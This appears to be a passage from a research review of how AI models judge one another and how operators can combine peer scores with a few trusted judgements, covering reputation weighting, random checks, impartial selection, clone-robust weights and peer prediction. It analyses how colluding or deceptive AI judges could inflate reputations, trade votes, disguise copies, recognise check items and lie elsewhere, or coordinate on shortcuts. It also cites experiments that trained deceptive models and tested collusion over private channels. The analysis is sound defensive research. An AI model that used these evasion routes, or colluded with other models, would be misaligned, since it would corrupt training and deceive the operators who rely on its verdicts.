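$$\bar s_i = \frac{\sum_k R_k\,s_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}.$$

The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one. After 1,000 prompts, all ten models train on the resulting pairs to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The researchers repeated this for eight rounds.

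Each duel also changes the reputations of the two models that took part. If model $i$ faces model $j$, the update is

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + (\bar s_i-\bar s_j)\,\tanh(D_i)\,\max\big(2\Phi(|z|)-1,\ m\big), \qquad z=\frac{R_i-R_j}{\sqrt{D_i^2+D_j^2}}.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how much model $i$'s reputation has varied recently, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $m$ is a small minimum. Reputation changes more when the score gap is larger, when the model's reputation has been unstable, and when the two models' reputations are further apart.

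As published, the last factor gives a strong model that beats a weak one the same bonus as a weak model that beats a strong one, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a bonus for beating a stronger opponent. If both models have $D$ = 1, winning by one point adds about 0.09 to the winner's reputation when their reputations differ by 0.2, and 0.64 when they differ by 2. In the Elo system, by contrast, a strong favourite gains little from winning. The published update can therefore widen a lead that began with a few lucky or dishonest verdicts.

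On ten of the 12 test sets, trained models scored higher than the starting models and four methods in which a model trains on its own output. Reputation updates seemed to help, because without them accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81.3% to 76.5%, slightly below the best starting model's 77.8%. But reputation also determines some of the pairings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting judges by reputation.

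The evidence for using reputation to decide who should judge is weaker. The correlation between a model's reputation and its actual performance averaged only 0.21 across the tasks. And a model gains reputation only by winning duels, not by judging well, so the strategy of EigenTrust's spies could also work here.

An error in the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose six honest judges each prefer answer A by one point, while two others, who share a bias, each prefer answer B by two. With equal weights, A wins by a quarter of a point on average. If the biased judges' reputations give them twice the weight of the others, B wins by a fifth of a point.

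All ten models then train to prefer B. In the next round, they may write more answers like B, and some honest judges may start to favour them too. The models that already wrote that way win more duels, gain reputation and have more influence over the next set of training pairs. Resetting the reputations would stop the weighting error, but the models would keep what they had learned from it.

The researchers choose the final model by testing all ten on held-out questions. This test can rule out a model that has become less accurate, but it would probably miss a bias that doesn't affect the model's answers to those questions, and it comes too late to correct the training pairs.

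*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by choosing prompts that currently seem most useful for training. One version also uses the peers' scores directly as rewards during training, instead of first turning them into pairs. It improved on Sparta Alignment's average performance by 2.1% to 7.4% across three groups of models.

These changes let dishonest judges influence more of the process. The system selects prompts partly by how difficult they appear and how far apart the two scores are, so judges who adjust their scores can make a chosen prompt come up more often. In the smallest group, of four models, only two judge each duel, so one dishonest judge would hold about half the vote at the start, when all reputations are equal. The new update also makes reputations change more slowly over time. In the examples shown, reputations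 settled after four or five of the eight rounds, which leaves less chance to correct an early mistake.

Neither paper's main experiments include dishonest judges. In their ethics statement, Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controls one model could inflate its reputation, distort the judging and damage the training of every other model. They call the reputation system only a partial safeguard and robustness an open problem.

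The closest measurements come from systems that combine models without this kind of training. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added malicious models to eight such systems and found that outside supervisors limited the damage better than the models did by policing one another.

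## Combining peer scores with a few trusted judgements

Outside supervision is expensive, so an operator needs to get as much as possible from a few trusted judgements. Trusted seeds and human restarts add these judgements to the random walk. Other methods change how the operator combines the scores, and some need no trusted judgement of the work.

### Finding the reliable raters

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied how to pick out good items when most raters may be dishonest. In their setting, each rater scores a random selection of items, and a share $h$ of the raters is reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The person in charge rates a few random items after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to those ratings.

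Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large cluster. If at least a fifth of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size, and a few trusted ratings are enough to identify the reliable one. But two raters seldom score the same items, so the algorithm first estimates each rater's full list of favourites, looking for a solution in which many lists coincide. It then averages the lists that best match the trusted ratings. All the lists have the same length, so a spammer can't gain influence by rating half of all items highly.

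Suppose there are as many items as raters, quality runs from 0 to 1, and the goal is to find the best share $\beta$ of the items. With 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most $\ell$ worse than the true best if each rater scores $k$ items and the person in charge scores $k_0$, where

$$k \gtrsim \frac{1}{\beta h^3 \ell^4}, \qquad k_0 \gtrsim \frac{\log\big(1/(h\beta\ell)\big)}{\beta \ell^2}.$$

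The symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. Neither number depends on how many items there are, so the same number of trusted ratings could be enough for ten thousand items or ten million. The number of trusted ratings also depends very little on what fraction of raters are reliable. If we set the constants to 1, with $\beta$ = 0.5 and $\ell$ = 0.2, the person in charge needs about 150 trusted ratings when half the raters are reliable and about 185 when a quarter are.

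If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the trusted ratings are necessary. The dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' whole pattern of scores with the items shuffled, and no one could tell from the ratings alone which pattern was real. Cheng and Friedman's attacker exploited the same symmetry by copying an entire network.

Ordinary raters have to do much more work. In the example, each would have to score about 10,000 items if half of the raters are reliable, and 80,000 if a quarter are. Steinhardt and colleagues think these numbers could probably be reduced. But the theorem as it stands requires at least as many raters as there are items for each to score, so it gives no guarantee for a panel of eight language models.

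Shared bias is a different problem because it weakens the theorem's guarantee. The theorem allows reliable raters to be harsh, lenient or noisy, provided they rank items roughly as the person in charge would. If they all rank a bad item above a good one, the upper bound on the loss grows by at least the gap in quality between the two. One serious mistake shared by all the reliable raters can therefore make the guarantee meaningless, even if the method still chooses well.

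### Random checks against trusted answers

A simpler use of trusted judgements is to test each judge separately. If a judge misreports 5% of items, the probability that 60 random checks catch at least one misreport is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. This holds however many items the judge has rated, but catching rarer misreports takes many more checks.

| Share of items misreported | Chance that 60 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
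|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A judge that lies only to help a partner may fall in the lower rows. When 37 models compete in pairs, each model appears in about 5% of comparisons, and the judge needs to lie only in those that its partner deserves to lose.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong answer proves dishonesty. An honest judge that errs on 10% of items will almost certainly make at least one mistake in 60 checks. It takes about 470 checks to distinguish this judge from one that also lies on 5% of items, and so is wrong on 15%, with a 5% chance of mistaking either judge for the other.

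Checks can also make careful judging pay. In the scheme that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse, a rater's report is compared with a trusted one with probability $p$, and otherwise the rater gets a fixed reward. Let $c$ be the cost of judging carefully, and let $y_h$ and $y_l$ be the average rewards, when checked, for careful and careless work. Honest effort is then the best choice, whatever the other raters do, if

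$$p \ge \frac{c}{y_h-y_l}.$$

Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class, where teaching assistants supplied the trusted grades.

The trusted grades could be noisy, but they had to track real quality better than any shortcut did. If the trusted graders favour long essays, everyone else will learn from the checks to favour them too. Some tasks have no single correct answer. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of translating a paragraph, which people can do equally well in several ways.

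Checks also fail if the checked items differ from the rest. An operator might use old exam questions because their answers are known, but a judge that recognises them can answer them honestly and lie about everything else. Even an honest judge's accuracy on exam questions may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on harder or more subjective work.

### Keeping participants' votes away from their own results

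Checks discourage lying by making it risky, while impartial selection removes one motive for it by ensuring that nobody's votes can affect their own chance of being selected. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that select $k$ of $n$ participants, ideally those with the most votes from the others, and assumes that participants care only about being selected themselves.

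No impartial rule without randomness can do this even tolerably well. Suppose A and B vote for each other, nobody else votes, and the rule selects only A. If B withdraws its vote, B becomes the only participant with a vote in its favor. But B's own vote must not affect B's result, so B still loses, and the winner has no votes. Alon and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur with any number of winners, as long as not everyone wins.

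Their solution is to split the participants into two groups at random, ignore votes within each group, and select half the winners from each group using the other group's votes. On average, the winners have at least a quarter of the votes that the best possible selection would have. The worst case, exactly a quarter, occurs when there is one winner to select and only one vote is cast. The recipient of that vote wins only if the rule draws the winner from the recipient's group and the voter is in the other group, each of which happens half the time. When there are many winners, splitting the participants into more groups brings the result close to the best possible.

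Later researchers improved the accuracy. Felix Fischer and Max Klimm proved a conjecture by Alon and colleagues that a rule for choosing one winner could guarantee half the best possible support. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) cites several other variants, including PeerNomination, which gains accuracy by letting the number of winners vary.

These rules don't stop vote trading. Suppose A, B and C are in one group, D, E and F are in another, and each group chooses one winner from the other. D and E honestly vote for A, while F votes for B. A and B honestly vote for D, while C votes for E. A and D win by two votes to one. If B switches its vote to E, E wins instead of D, but B gains nothing. If E votes for B in exchange, B also wins, and both traders have beaten candidates with more honest support.

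The traders don't need to know the groups in advance, because a vote for a partner in the same group doesn't count. They land in different groups half the time with two groups and 80% of the time with five. Using more groups therefore preserves more honest votes but lets more trades succeed.

This has no good fix within the same framework. Alon and colleagues proved that when a rule selects $k$ winners from $n$ participants and also prevents any two of them from both gaining by a trade, it can guarantee at most $k/(n-1)$ of the best possible support. For ten winners among 100 participants, that is 10.1%, compared with 10% from choosing winners at random.

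An operator who knows which participants belong together, such as one developer's models, can do better by putting them in the same group. Most current rankings of language models aren't impartial even in the basic sense. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), for example, each model ranks anonymised answers, including its own. Removing self-votes wouldn't make an eigenvector ranking impartial, because a model's votes for others still affect how much score flows back to it.

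### Sharing one weight among near-copies

A developer that enters many copies of a model gets many votes. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a weighting scheme in which near-duplicates share weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer had benchmark tasks in mind, because several similar tasks can dominate an average, but the mathematics applies equally to judges.

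The method places each judge at a point in space, with similar judges close together, and draws a ball of radius $r$ around each point. Every location inside a ball has one vote, which it splits equally among the judges whose balls cover it. The weight of judge $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{V}\int_{B(x)} \frac{dz}{m(z)},$$

where $B(x)$ is the judge's ball, $m(z)$ is the number of balls that cover location $z$, and $V$ is the total volume that the balls cover. Three judges far apart get a third each. If one of them adds 97 exact copies, the 98 identical judges still share a third, whereas with equal votes they would hold 98%.

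Berriaud and Wattenhofer proved that these weights change smoothly when judges move a little, and that adding a copy has almost no effect on the relative weights of judges more than two radii away. They criticise an earlier proposal by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues because its weights can jump when a copy moves slightly and can be very different for two almost identical items.

Disguising copies restores their weight. If the three judges lie on a line and one of them adds a copy, the pair's share is 33% when the two are identical, 43% when they are one radius apart, and 50% when they are two radii apart. Disguise is easier when the space has many dimensions, as it usually does when software represents text as a list of numbers. In 100 dimensions, two balls whose centres are half a radius apart overlap by only about 1% of their volume, so each copy gets nearly a full weight.

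The method lets the operator choose how to measure distance between judges, and that choice determines what would disguise a copy. If distance is based on the judges' votes, a copy can vote differently on comparisons that its owner doesn't care about. Accurate judges would also share a weight because they agree, while an erratic judge would keep a full weight.

An attacker could use the rule against an honest judge by adding near-copies of it. Nine near-copies would reduce the judge's weight from a third to a thirtieth, and they could vote honestly until the attacker wanted to swing a particular comparison. A distance based on developer, training data or shared model weights would be harder to exploit, but the operator would have to obtain that information.

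### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction uses no trusted answers. It rewards raters when their reports help predict other raters' reports, on the theory that honest raters are all responding to the same facts. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), a suitable score must never give raters a higher expected reward for distorting their reports, and it must give zero for unrelated reports.

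Rewarding raters for agreeing lacks the second property, because they can all agree by calling every item good. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that under such a rule, even raters who begin honestly tend to drift towards an uninformative consensus. A common correction subtracts the agreement two raters would show on unrelated items. Suppose half the items are good and each rater independently judges 80% of all items correctly. The table gives each rater's average score.

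| How both raters report | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on unrelated items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Good" if the item is long (half are) | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for calling everything good, but raters who judge by length earn nearly three times as much as honest ones and do less work. Gao and colleagues proved that any scoring rule has this problem in some settings if it uses only the raters' reports, without prior information about how honest reports should be distributed. In those settings, every rater would be better off coordinating on an irrelevant feature that takes little effort to judge.

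Random checks are less effective when unchecked raters still get a peer-prediction score. Suppose careful judging takes effort worth 0.03 points, the trusted answers are always right, and the checks use the same kind of score. When checked, careful raters average 0.3 and raters who judge by length average zero. If unchecked raters get a fixed reward, checking 10% of reports is enough to make careful judging the best choice. If they get the peer-prediction score, the operator has to check 56% before careful raters earn more as a group than length-based ones.

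Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they examined could work with fewer checks than plain checking. Under either method the operator has to persuade each rater individually, but with peer prediction the operator also has to outweigh the reward for going along with the group.

People sometimes coordinate in this way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which paid online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and soon settled on untruthful reports that paid more. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), the workers told the truth more often when their pay was fixed. However, Gao and colleagues cite three other studies in which people reported truthfully.

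The theory also assumes that raters care only about their reward. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) excludes, for example, a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. The colluders in earlier sections had this kind of motive. They wanted a certain page, paper or model to win, and might accept a lower score as judges to achieve it.

### Peer prediction with language models

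Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used three models with about 7 billion parameters each to judge whether answers were correct. For each pair of judges, they counted how often both said "correct" ($n_{11}$), both said "incorrect" ($n_{00}$), or the two disagreed ($n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$), and calculated

$$n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}.$$

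The judges adjust their votes over ten rounds to increase the reward, which is the product of the results from two separate batches of questions. A judge that always says "correct" scores zero, because two of the counts are zero.

After this process, the judges' majority vote was right on 70.7% of questions in MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.0%. On the much harder GPQA, accuracy was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

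A judge that reverses every verdict earns the same reward as an honest one, because the reversal changes the sign of both results. The proof that the reward favors honesty also requires judges' errors to be independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because the models run separately. But Kohli's nine judges also ran separately, and they made many of the same mistakes.

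Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to written answers. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, with and without seeing another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant that wrote $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then used these scores to retrain it to be honest. With an expert of only 135 million parameters, the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a conventional judge, the judge's grades identified honest answers worse than chance. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert.

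Qiu and colleagues suggest that a helpful or misleading hint greatly affects a weak expert's predictions because the expert can't work out the answer alone, and that a stronger expert needs the hint less. In one test, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Results also varied by field. Across topics within a field, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge they tended to be lower where accuracy was higher (−0.56).

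The number of deceivers mattered too. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when only one member was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher until three of the four were deceptive, when results were mixed. The deceivers followed the same kind of prompt but didn't coordinate, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to later work.

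Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked a judge whether two answers concerned the same source document, rather than which answer was better. The judge's success at telling real pairs from shuffled ones measured how much information the answers shared. The researchers then altered answers to mislead the judge. This method separated faithful answers from problematic ones with scores of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for judges that rated quality.

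Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that participants could defeat the method by adding shared but useless material. EigenBench's greenbeards couldn't defeat it with a fixed secret word, because the word would appear in shuffled pairs too. They would need a word that changed with the document, such as the last word of the document's first sentence.

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes a version of peer scoring that uses no peers, so the model has nobody to collude with. The method runs one model repeatedly on the same task and compares how often its answers match each other with how often they match answers to other tasks. Robertson proves that this can measure exactly how much the answers reveal about the task. But a model that gives each question its own wrong answer, and repeats it on every run, reveals as much as one that is always right.

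Peer prediction also helps little once models have converged. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. If every response in a training group is the same, all the rewards are equal, so training neither reinforces nor corrects the shared answer.

It is less clear how readily models coordinate without instructions. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a private channel and measured whether they gained at the group's expense. The agents gained with 79% of models when told to maximise their joint reward, and with 58% when told nothing. Any gain above zero counted, so noise alone could account for much of the 58%.

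### What each method needs from outside

The methods differ in what someone outside the group of raters has to supply, and in whether anyone could supply it for work that people can't judge.

| Method | Outside input | If people can't judge the work |
|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | Trusted ratings of a random sample of the real items | Unavailable, unless the results become clear later |
| Random checks | Trusted answers to items that judges can't recognise as checks | Available only for items whose answers are known in some other way |
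| Impartial selection | A random split, and ideally a list of who is connected to whom | Available, but secret partners can still trade votes |
| Clone-robust weights | A measure of how similar two judges are | Partly available from developers' records, but not for disguised copies |
| Peer prediction | None, provided raters respond honestly to the same facts | Available, but a shared shortcut can pay better than the truth |

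Operators can create some trusted answers even for work they can't judge in general, by planting a bug in a program or altering one step in a computer-checked proof. Planted errors suit random checks, because the operator knows the answer in advance, but not the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, which needs ratings of a random sample of the real work. A judge that finds every planted bug may still miss, or choose to overlook, the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.
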